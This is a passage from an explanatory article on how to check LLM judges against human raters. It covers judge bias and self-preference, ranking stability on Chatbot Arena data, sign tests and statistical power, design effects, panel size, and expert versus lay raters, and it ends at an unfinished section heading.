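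A judge's errors can hurt one system more than the other even when the judge has no preference for either. Judges do worst on close calls, as Fan and colleagues found with small margins, and one system may win mostly close calls. Suppose X is slightly better on 60 tasks, where the judge agrees with the experts 55% of the time, and Y is far better on the other 40, where it agrees 90% of the time. The judge picks X on 33 of the first 60 tasks and 4 of the other 40, so X's win rate falls from 0.60 to 0.37. An expert panel that only counts wins would name X, so the judge would fail the test, although one could argue that Y is the better system because its wins are larger.

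### Errors that cancel

Some errors that look serious don't change which of two systems scores higher. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores correlate with the human scores at 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The researchers count this as a failure because they want judges that reproduce human scores. The error is harmless when comparing two systems, as long as both lose the same 0.3 points.

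*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that equal error rates across systems are enough to identify the ranking when a judge has only two possible scores to give, but not when it has three or more. With pass and fail, a system that produces more good answers also gets more passes, even from a judge that fails many good answers. With partial credit, the order can reverse. Suppose X earns half a point on every task, for a true mean of 0.50, while Y earns a full point on 45% of tasks and nothing on the rest, for a mean of 0.45. If the judge recognises full and zero scores correctly but marks half of the middling answers as zero, whichever system they come from, X's mean falls to 0.25 while Y's stays at 0.45, which puts Y ahead.

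Running the judge several times removes random error but not a systematic preference. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each scored 300 answers three times. They gave the same score all three times on 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, yet their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the mean of nine human ratings. The people agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlations. The judges also scored the answers too high, by an average of 23 and 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. All the answers came from one small model, so the study doesn't show whether this inflation would have favoured one system over another.

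### Five judges on the same votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement at both levels on the same data from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user enters a request, reads answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one. The human reference for each comparison is therefore a single user's vote, not an expert's judgement. *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper that introduced the site, describes it as free and open to all users.

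Han and Kim selected 4,000 of these comparisons between nine systems, about 120 for each of 33 pairs of systems. Five judges from three companies evaluated every comparison twice, once in each order. If a judge picked the same system both times, that system won; otherwise the result was a tie. Han and Kim then ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes.

Before seeing these verdicts, they used earlier work to predict that the judges would often disagree with users on single comparisons but still rank the systems in much the same order. They report that Gera and colleagues (2025) assessed 48 judges by how well the resulting rankings matched a leaderboard based on human preferences, and found that a judge's quality on single items can differ from its quality at ranking systems. Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference when they varied the inputs, the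 comparison format and the way of combining verdicts. Brocai and Becker (2026), who studied the ranking of texts, offer the explanation that disagreements concentrate on texts of nearly equal quality and so do little damage to the ranking.

As predicted, item-level agreement was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the rankings were much less stable than expected. Kendall's tau with the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, whereas Han and Kim had predicted more than 0.8.

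They also looked at the 23 pairs of systems for which the users' preference was too large to be a likely product of chance. A judge "decided" such a pair if its own preference was equally clear:

| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Clear pairs decided, of 23 | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
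| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

Nine systems form 36 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge put 2 of them in the opposite order from the users, 0.67 means 6, and 0.17 means 15.

Restricting the second test to clear pairs is sensible, because the users' ranking can depend on very few votes. Researchers at MIT and IBM Research found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

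The kappas make the judges look worse than they are, partly because of ties. Han and Kim left out comparisons that users had called a tie, but the judges called ties on 12% to 22% of the rest, and each of these counts as a disagreement. If users' votes and judges' verdicts split about evenly between the left and right answers, the kappas imply that GPT-6 Luna matched the user on about 54% of the comparisons where it picked a winner, and the other four judges on 63% to 70%. The two best judges were therefore well short of perfect on individual comparisons, but they got the direction right on nearly every clear pair.

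Luna's low agreement alone can't explain its seven wrong conclusions. A judge that was right 54% of the time, with errors that favoured neither side, would shrink the users' margins to less than a tenth of their size. With about 120 comparisons per pair, it would have left almost every pair undecided. Luna instead reached a firm conclusion on 14 pairs and was wrong on half of them, which suggests that its errors favoured one side.

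### Which systems the judges favoured

The direction of those errors shows up when Han and Kim compare each judge's scores with the users' votes by the company that made the system. The figures below are in percentage points, and a positive number means that the judge favoured the company's systems more than users did:

| Judge | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
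| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Judges' preference for their own company's systems explains some of this. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all showed it, and both Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, whereas users ranked it seventh. But Haiku marked down its own company's systems, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's. So even a judge from a company that made neither system can make errors that favour one of them.

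The users' ranking has Google's and OpenAI's systems in the first four places and Anthropic's in the last three. Luna's preferences oppose this order, which is consistent with its many reversals. Haiku's and Flash-Lite's preferences agree with it, so their success doesn't prove that they were unbiased. In the formula, a bias may have added to the lead of systems that were already ahead.

A more favourable explanation is that these two judges track what most users would choose. Single votes are noisy, so such a judge would show larger margins than the votes do. One vote per comparison isn't enough to distinguish this from a bias toward Google's models that happened to favour the stronger system. The difference would matter on a new pair of systems, because a biased judge would do badly if the Google model were the weaker one.

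The tau values also can't distinguish noise from a systematic preference, because a ranking of only nine systems is too coarse. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but placed the disagreements at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range these simulations produced.

### How many verdicts each pair needed

For the pairs on which users favoured one system by at least ten points, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons. They recorded the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples reproduced the users' direction:

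| Source of verdicts | 25 | 50 | 100 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite (same counts for each) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

The zero in the users' row mostly follows from the design, because the full set of votes defines the right answer and a ten-point lead nearly always shows in 100 votes. The difference between the judges is more informative. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to match the users' direction on all but one of the 23 pairs, while Luna failed to match it on 16 of them at any sample size tested.

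When a judge never settled a pair, its win rate was either on the wrong side of one half or too close to one half for 100 verdicts to show which side it was on. More verdicts would help only in the second case, though they would have been easy to buy, since all the judging in the study cost about $157. Han and Kim instead recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. They also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge's bias can disturb a ranking even when its accuracy is high.

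### Checking one judge with another

Developers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both agree. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, the three low-cost judges, on the 23 clear pairs:

| Judges that had to agree | Pairs decided, of 23 | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
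| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

Averaged over the judges, requiring a second judge to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. The entire gain came from filtering out Luna's errors. A developer who started with Luna would have gone from 7 correct conclusions out of 14 to 7 out of 8. One who started with Haiku and added Luna would have gone from 22 out of 23 to 7 out of 8, losing 15 correct conclusions and keeping the one mistake. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite brought no gain, because both were wrong about the same pair.

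Without human labels, the developer can't tell which of these situations applies. Disagreement between two judges is a useful warning that at least one is unreliable, but two judges can also agree on a wrong conclusion. The benefit also depends on a single poor judge, Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, and a different setting might have changed the result. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge for a practical reason, but they had already seen some of the results.

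Adding more judges may not help much if they share the same preferences. In September 2026, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, published its own analysis, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which it summarises as finding that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim report that twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 for the analysis. The models agreed with one another far more often than with the users, and even when all twelve chose the same response, the user had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

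The twelve judges were not necessarily wrong in the remaining 39.4% of cases. If a user picks an answer that most people would reject, every competent judge will disagree with that user. In Han and Kim's study, three low-cost judges all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the comparisons that all three decided, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Shared bias could explain the difference, but so could unusual user votes. The system-level results give some support to the unusual-votes explanation, because such votes largely average out at that level and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion there.

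Users also have systematic preferences. When LMArena (now Arena) adjusted its ranking for the length and formatting of answers, the order of the models changed. A judge that ignores formatting would therefore seem lopsided compared with these users, even if its verdicts were better. Han and Kim suggest that Opus and Sonnet, the two larger models, may have matched the users less well because they weigh correctness more and presentation less. Han and Kim didn't test this, but if it is true, a panel of experts might agree with Opus more often than with Haiku.

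## How many items, comparisons and experts a check needs

In their test of research plans, Goel and colleagues compared 2 models on 100 goals and had 25 experts make 300 choices. Each of these numbers limits a different claim, though a paper could quote any of them as the size of its test. The number of goals limits how confidently we can say which model these experts prefer. The number of experts limits how well that preference generalizes to other experts. The number of model pairs, here only one, limits what the test shows about the judge's verdicts on other pairs.

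### Matching directions and coin tosses

A coin toss would match the experts' choice between two systems half the time, but it would match their choices on all of five separate pairs only about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Five matches are therefore much stronger evidence than one, but only if the comparisons are independent, meaning that a match on one doesn't make a match on the next more likely.

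Comparisons within a paper are rarely independent. Suppose a team compares five new systems with the same baseline and the experts prefer the new system every time. A judge that gave all six systems random scores would match the experts on all five comparisons whenever the baseline got the lowest score, which would happen one time in six. If all five new systems also write longer outputs than the baseline, a judge that favours longer outputs will match the experts on all five, and the five matches then provide no more evidence than one.

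The five criteria in the research-plan study have the same problem. The same experts judged all five on the same pairs of plans, so an expert who liked a plan overall probably rated it higher on several criteria. The 42 matches out of 45 in the study of PowerPoint figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from two rankings of only ten configurations, and a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

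### The sign test and its power

The sign test shows whether the experts' preference on one pair of systems could easily be luck. The tester drops the ties, counts the decisive judgements n and the number k that favour the leading system, and works out how often n coin tosses would give a split at least as lopsided:

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgements out of n. The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, because the coin flips could have come out in favour of either system. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. With ten decisive judgements, a split of 8 to 2 gives a p of 0.11 and a split of 9 to 1 gives 0.02.

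The power of a test is the probability that it comes out significant when there is a real preference to find. For a true win rate w among decisive judgements, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

n ≈ [(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − ½)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The required number grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead roughly quadruples it. The middle column below applies a weaker standard, that the majority of judgements should fall on the right side 95% of the time:

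| True win rate | Judgements for the majority to be right 95% of the time | Judgements for a significant result 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 270 | about 783 |
| 60% | about 65 | about 194 |
| 70% | about 15 | about 47 |
| 80% | about 7 | about 20 |

The weaker standard explains why 25 verdicts often reproduced the direction of the users' preference in Han and Kim's study, where the pairs had clear leads. Someone who sees only the result needs a stronger standard, because a 34 to 31 split may reflect a real preference, but two equally good systems would often produce the same split.

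The figures include only decisive judgements, so a team needs more comparisons if some end in ties. If 30% are ties, as in the PowerPoint study, it needs about 277 comparisons to get 194 decisive ones. Goel and colleagues allotted 45 minutes to each comparison, and at that rate even 194 comparisons would take about 146 hours.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem to the attention of language researchers. In its example, where 65% of people prefer system B, a test with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 people detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 (72%) favour the same system, so every significant result for B overstates the true 65%. If the true preference is only 52%, more than a quarter of the significant results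 from 25 people will favour the less preferred system.

Card and colleagues judged that the most typical design for human rating studies was too small to detect the differences researchers were looking for. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a 2021 count in which the median study had people rate 100 texts, and only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis of the ratings. If each text gave one decisive judgement, 100 texts would be enough to detect a win rate of about 64%. Differences between better systems are harder to detect, because their outputs differ less often and more subtly.

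Card and colleagues propose simulating the study before running it. The team planning the study assumes a true preference, generates thousands of artificial data sets of the planned size and applies the test to each. The share of results that are significant and in the right direction is the study's estimated power. Since nobody knows the true preference in advance, the team repeats this for a range of values. Calculating power afterwards from the observed result is a known mistake, because a lucky result makes the study look better designed than it was.

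### Three experts on one item

The sign test assumes that judgements are independent, but judgements of the same item are not. If one plan is plainly better than the other, all three experts who read the pair will probably choose it. Their votes show that this plan is better, but they give little evidence about which system would win on the next goal.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

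design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per item and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same item. For choices between two outputs, ρ is roughly the kappa between two experts. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements.

Suppose three experts each judge the same 50 pairs, for 150 judgements in total, and the correlation ρ between judgements of the same pair is 0.4. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, so the 150 judgements are equivalent to about 83 independent ones. If they split 90 to 60, a sign test on all 150 gives a p-value of 0.02, but correcting for the correlation raises it to about 0.07. The correction grows as the experts agree more. If they always agreed, the 150 judgements would be equivalent to only 50.

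A simple way to avoid the problem is to take the majority vote on each item and run the sign test on items. Another is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws whole items at random, with all their judgements, and records how much the win rate varies from draw to draw.

In the research-plan study, the experts agreed so little on individual goals that ρ was close to zero, so clustering by goal barely reduced the effective sample size. Judgements also cluster by expert, and each of the 25 experts made 12 on average. If some experts lean towards elaborate plans and others towards simple ones, judgements by the same person will be correlated. Even a correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55 and reduce the effective number of judgements from 300 to about 194. The published margin of error, 5.3 points, is almost exactly what 300 independent judgements would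 give. Correcting for a correlation of 0.05 would raise it to about 6.5 points, which still leaves the experts' 70% far above 50%.

### Many items and two experts

Clustering by expert becomes much more serious with a very small panel. Every expert has a personal win rate, the share of comparisons in which they would choose system A if they could judge an unlimited number of items. Let τ be the standard deviation of these personal win rates across the profession. With E experts and N judgements, leaving aside the clustering by item, the standard error of the panel's win rate W is roughly

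SE ≈ √(τ²/E + W(1 − W)/N)

More items shrink only the second term. Suppose τ is 10 points and the win rate is 60%. Two experts who make 200 judgements between them give a margin of error of about 15 points. If they make 1,000 judgements, the margin falls only to about 14 points, because nearly all of it comes from having just two experts. Ten experts who make 200 judgements between them reduce the margin to about 9 points.

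In practice the situation is worse because τ is unknown, and two experts give almost no information about it. If one prefers A in 62% of comparisons and the other in 68%, the usual 95% interval for the average expert runs from 27% to 103%. With five experts and the same spread, the interval would extend about 5 points either side of the average.

The sign test leads to a similar conclusion if each expert counts as one observation. Even if every expert prefers A overall, a panel of five gives a two-sided p of 0.06, and it takes six experts to get below 0.05. More items will help, however, if the claim is only about the particular experts on the panel, as when a hospital wants a judge that matches its own two oncologists.

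Ignoring variation between raters makes results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) extended the bootstrap to model this variation as well as variation between items. This raised the p-values, and reaching significance took larger annotation budgets. The method needs a record of which rater gave which answer, which public data sets often omit.

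### Splitting a budget between items and raters

A team that can pay for 200 judgements might spread them over 200 items or collect five on each of 40. The design effect gives the number of independent judgements that each plan is worth:

| Plan | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one expert each | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 items, two experts each | 182 | 154 | 125 |
| 40 items, five experts each | 143 | 91 | 59 |

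To find out which system the experts prefer, one judgement per item is best whenever ρ is above zero. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same with real ratings. Repeating a study was consistently more likely to produce the same ranking of systems when the study had one rating for each of n documents than when it had two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

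*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. It simulated raters and pairs of models based on seven data sets, and found that with a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. The 2026 work on annotator modelling also favours more responses per item, combined with metrics sensitive to how the responses are distributed.

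The difference probably comes from what the studies measure. A win rate requires only an average over many items, and judging a new item improves that estimate more than getting another opinion on an old one. A metric based on the spread of people's answers to an item requires many answers to that item. A directional test falls under the first case, so it is usually better to add items than to collect more opinions on each one.

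Item-level agreement is a partial exception, because the judge's score depends on how good the expert consensus is. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of all experts would prefer one side, and a judge always picks that side. It will match a single expert 70% of the time, the majority of three experts 78% of the time and the majority of five 84% of the time. Agreement rates from panels of different sizes therefore aren't comparable. A test of whether the judge could replace an expert, such as the alternative annotator test, also needs several experts on each item.

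For most directional tests, a sensible plan is to recruit as many experts as the budget allows and give them mostly different items, with a small share judged by two experts. With 200 judgements, ten experts could cover 180 items, 20 of them twice. The overlap gives a rough idea of how much the experts agree. Without it, nobody can tell whether an automatic judge that matches them 65% of the time is doing badly or as well as possible.

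### Choosing which items the experts read

Random selection is the usual way to pick items, but a small random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Unell and colleagues developed Metric Match to reduce this risk when estimating how strongly a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Other language models first score every item, which costs little, and a program calculates how well the judge agrees with them on the full set. The program then draws 20 random subsets, each with as many items as the experts can label, and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to that on the full set. The experts label only that subset.

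Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, each with 300 items. Its estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the true correlation than those from random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 labels were as useful as 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, using 25 fewer labels saves $1,041.67.

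Despite these averages, the gain is unreliable in a single study. Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of cases when Unell and colleagues averaged the error over 40 trials, but in only 53.8% of individual trials, and a developer normally runs only one. The advantage was largest for budgets of five or ten labels and had mostly disappeared in single trials with 50 labels.

The method also depends on the other models disagreeing with the judge in ways that people would. Unell and colleagues tested it mainly on correlations between scores, not on which of two systems comes out ahead. For a directional test, random selection has an advantage because the sign test then applies without further assumptions.

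### Fifty participants and ten pairs of reports

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, used many experts on very few items. Their system proposes research ideas that fit the existing literature but that current researchers are unlikely to think of. An automated pipeline turned ideas from this system and from other methods into research reports, which GPT-5.5 compared in pairs. To check GPT-5.5's judgements, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, with five people on each of ten pairs.

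The judge picked the same report as the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. Random guessing would match at least 8 with probability 56/1,024, or 0.055. This one-sided figure is reasonable here because only agreement above chance would count in the judge's favour; the two-sided figure is 0.11. The test had little chance of giving a clear answer, since only 9 or 10 matches would have been significant, and a judge that truly matches such majorities 80% of the time would match at least 9 only 38% of the time.

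The individual votes contain more information. The judge matched 34 of the 50 votes, or 68%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 80%. Artiles and colleagues resampled whole pairs to get the interval, which correctly allows for five votes being on the same reports, but such intervals tend to be too narrow with only ten pairs. The interval excludes 50%, so there is some evidence that the judge does better than chance.

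Two participants who read the same pair agreed 58% of the time. That figure lies well within the judge's interval, so the data are too limited to support Artiles and colleagues' conclusion that the judge tracks the consensus more closely than a typical individual expert does. Fifty coin tosses grouped in the same way would produce agreement of 58% or more about 9% of the time, so it isn't certain that the participants were responding to the same qualities in the reports.

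Assuming that every participant picked a side, only two combinations of votes fit the published figures of 58% agreement, 34 matching votes and 8 matching majorities. Either one pair was unanimous, six split 4 to 1 and three split 3 to 2, or three were unanimous and seven split 3 to 2. In both cases, at least three majorities depended on a single vote, and the judge missed at least one of these. One different vote could therefore have changed the judge's result from 8 out of 10 to 7 or 9.

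Artiles and colleagues then rely on GPT-5.5 for most of their evidence on quality, including a tournament in which it compared the originality of ideas from short descriptions. The ten pairs consisted of finished reports, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 judges short descriptions. Ten pairs are also too few to show whether experts would rank the four methods in the same order as GPT-5.5 did.

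### Three raters and 150 prompts

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, made the opposite choice. They trained four language models with a reward that combines a rubric, an overall grade and, where possible, program checks. For one of the four, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they compared the versions from before and after training on 150 prompts for writing and other open-ended tasks. Four model judges and three people compared the anonymised answers, with these results for the trained version:

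| Rater | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half | Share of decisive judgements won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 0.71 | 84% |
| Person 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 0.72 | 83% |
| Person 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Majority of the three | 76 | 61 | 13 | 0.71 | 85% |
| Majority of the four model judges | 95 | 35 | 20 | 0.75 | 83% |

The columns list wins, ties and losses, in that order. Person 3 preferred the trained version 68 times, judged the two versions tied 70 times, and preferred the untrained version 12 times. A reader who mistook the ties for losses would wrongly conclude that this person narrowly preferred the untrained version.

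The majority vote, which counts each prompt once rather than three times, gives 76 wins in 89 decisive prompts. Two equally good models would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a billion tries. Weng and colleagues describe the check as a small diagnostic not designed for statistical power, but the lead was so large that the check had ample power to show which model was preferred on prompts like these.

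More prompts would not fix the check's main limits. The three raters were ordinary users whom Weng and colleagues recruited internally, so their close agreement may partly reflect a shared background, and it can't support a claim about experts. The check also covers only one of the four trained models. The totals don't show whether people and model judges preferred the same answers. Given these totals, the two majorities would coincide on about 43% of prompts even if their verdicts were unrelated.

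### Panels in healthcare

Healthcare is a field where one might expect large panels, because mistakes are costly and experts have recognised qualifications. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, searched six databases and found 49 studies that used a language model as a judge. They counted the human evaluators in each:

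| Human evaluators | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 21 | 42.9% |
| 5 to 19 | 10 | 20.4% |
| 20 or more | 5 | 10.2% |

The median number of evaluators was two across all the studies and three among those that had any. More than two thirds of the studies had fewer than five evaluators, too few for even a unanimous panel to give a significant result about experts in general. The evaluators ranged from graduate students to specialists with decades of experience, and six studies did not state their evaluators' qualifications. Much larger panels are possible, since one study involved 262 physicians and another involved 49 clinicians from 14 specialties.

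Panel size matters most where experts disagree. According to the review, agreement between judges and people was highest for structured documentation, at 0.82 to 0.93, and ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. On the complex tasks, physicians agreed with each other hardly more than with the models. A panel of two or three can be enough to check whether a summary lists every medication, but it can easily give an unrepresentative verdict on a difficult diagnosis.

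### Finding no significant disagreement

A paper with a small panel may report that the experts' ratings did not differ significantly from the judge's and present this as agreement, but this result is easier to get with a smaller panel. Suppose a judge prefers system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, and the experts prefer A in 12 of 25. The difference is not significant, even though the experts slightly prefer B. Their true win rate for A could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 69%, so the data are compatible with both near-perfect agreement with the judge and a strong preference for B.

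In *The Alien Space of Science*, ten raters scored one idea from each of four methods on a five-point scale. The paper's new system and Claude Opus 4.7 both averaged 4.03, and Artiles and colleagues conclude that a single idea from either one reads as equally good. But their standard errors imply a margin of error of about half a point either way on the difference between the two, so the survey could have missed a difference larger than Claude's 0.28-point lead over randomly combined concepts.

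A small panel that contradicts the judge is also weak evidence. If experts in general prefer A in 60% of comparisons, a sample of 25 decisive judgements will favour B about 15% of the time, and a judge that correctly picks A will then seem wrong. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* mentions a suggestion that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human ratings when there are too few ratings. To show agreement, a team must first decide how large a difference it would accept, then collect enough judgements to rule out a larger one.

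## How the experts' background changes the result

A margin of error accounts for chance in which people a team recruits from a group, but not for the choice of group, and published checks use the word "expert" for very different people. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience and valued the time of those from large law firms at $1,000 an hour. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired four people with PhDs and one with a master's degree through a freelance website, for about $31 an hour. The panel that compared research plans for Goel and colleagues included graduate students.

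Small expert panels differ in their raters' field of training, seniority, knowledge of the exact topic and stake in the result. Any of these differences can add noise or bias the verdict towards one system. If the verdict is biased, recruiting more raters with the same background makes it look more certain without correcting the bias.

### How a different panel can prefer a different system

Suppose system X is more accurate and system Y writes more polished answers. The two answers differ in accuracy on half of the tasks, and X's answer is the more accurate one in 80% of those. Y's answer is the more polished one on 70% of tasks, whichever answer is more accurate. A rater who notices a difference in accuracy picks the more accurate answer, and otherwise picks the more polished one. If the rater notices a share d of the differences in accuracy, X's win rate is

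W = 0.5d × 0.8 + (1 − 0.5d) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.25d

Raters who notice every difference give X a win rate of 55%. Raters who notice 60% of them prefer Y, giving X a win rate of only 45%. When raters in the second group miss an error, they decide by polish, where Y has the advantage, so their mistakes are one-sided, as an automatic judge's can be. An automatic judge that also misses many errors would agree with the second group, not the first, about which system is better.

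### Experts and crowd workers on the same summaries

SummEval is a collection of 1,700 machine-written summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement within and between the two groups. Like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, but it works with more than two raters and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

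The experts agreed well with one another on consistency (0.798), less well on fluency (0.588) and least on relevance (0.398). The crowd workers' agreement with one another was between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four criteria. Agreement between the two groups was highest on relevance, at 0.247.

Carelessness among crowd workers can't fully explain the low agreement between the two groups. If both groups were judging the same quality and differed only in how noisy their ratings were, agreement between them should fall between the levels of agreement within each group. For relevance, that would be between about 0.4 and 0.5, well above the actual 0.247. The crowd workers also agreed with one another on relevance more than the experts did, so they seem to have shared an idea of relevance that differed from the experts'. Part of the gap could come from one group scoring more strictly, which lowers alpha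 without changing which system scores higher. The figures also measure agreement on single summaries, so they don't show whether the two groups would rank the summarising systems differently.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three language models with both the experts and the crowd workers. The models' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.726 on consistency to below zero in some cases on fluency. The crowd workers' ratings differed from those of both the experts and the models. A developer who validated one of these judges on factual consistency would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which group they used as the reference.

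A much broader comparison seems to point the other way. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 data sets with human ratings into JUDGE-BENCH and tested 11 language models on it. Where people had given graded scores, every model's scores correlated more strongly with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, but they call this explanation speculative.

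The effect of raters' expertise is hard to test with the JUDGE-BENCH data because experts and non-experts mostly rated different things. In one data set, non-experts rated how plausible a reply was in a telephone conversation, and GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with theirs. In another, experts rated translations from English into German, and the correlation was 0.22. Both the raters and the task differ between these data sets, and translations may be harder for the model to grade. SummEval avoids this problem because both groups rated the same summaries, though it covers only one task. The models in JUDGE-BENCH are also several generations old, so the result is a reason to check which group a current judge agrees with, but it can't be used to predict the answer.

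### What lay raters of emotional support miss

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a case where training changes what people notice. They took about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 reply to each one three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. They then measured three behaviours in the replies: "soothe" (comfort and reassurance), "reframe" (offering another way to see the situation) and "endorse" (agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame). If a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care, a reply can soothe the user without endorsing that explanation.

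Two automatic judges found that both the friend and the therapist replies soothed more than the plain ones. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite. Chi and colleagues consider endorsement a possible risk because it may strengthen an interpretation that keeps someone distressed, but they did not measure effects on users.

Two raters from a university counselling programme checked 60 of the replies for these behaviours. Ninety-four American adults without this training did the same with a simplified checklist, about three people to a reply. When both trained raters had marked a behaviour as present, most of the lay raters for that reply agreed in 86% of cases for soothing and 67% for reframing, but only 60% (18 of 30) for endorsing. The lay raters rarely reported endorsement where both trained raters had found none, so most of their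 errors on endorsement were failures to notice it.

The lay raters also rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the plain replies, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. A developer who asked such people which version was better would have found almost no difference, even though the replies differed in a way a clinician might care about.

The trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (kappa 0.40, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.64), so the reference is uncertain, and 18 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 42% to 75%. Chi and colleagues also asked the trained raters only to identify behaviours, not to judge which reply was better. The study therefore shows that lay ratings of helpfulness can miss a difference in content, but it doesn't show that clinicians would prefer the therapist's replies.

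The two automatic judges came closer to the trained raters' average on endorsement (kappa 0.63 and 0.65) than the lay raters' average did (0.41). Validating these judges against lay raters would have made the judges look worse than they were.

### How well the raters know the topic

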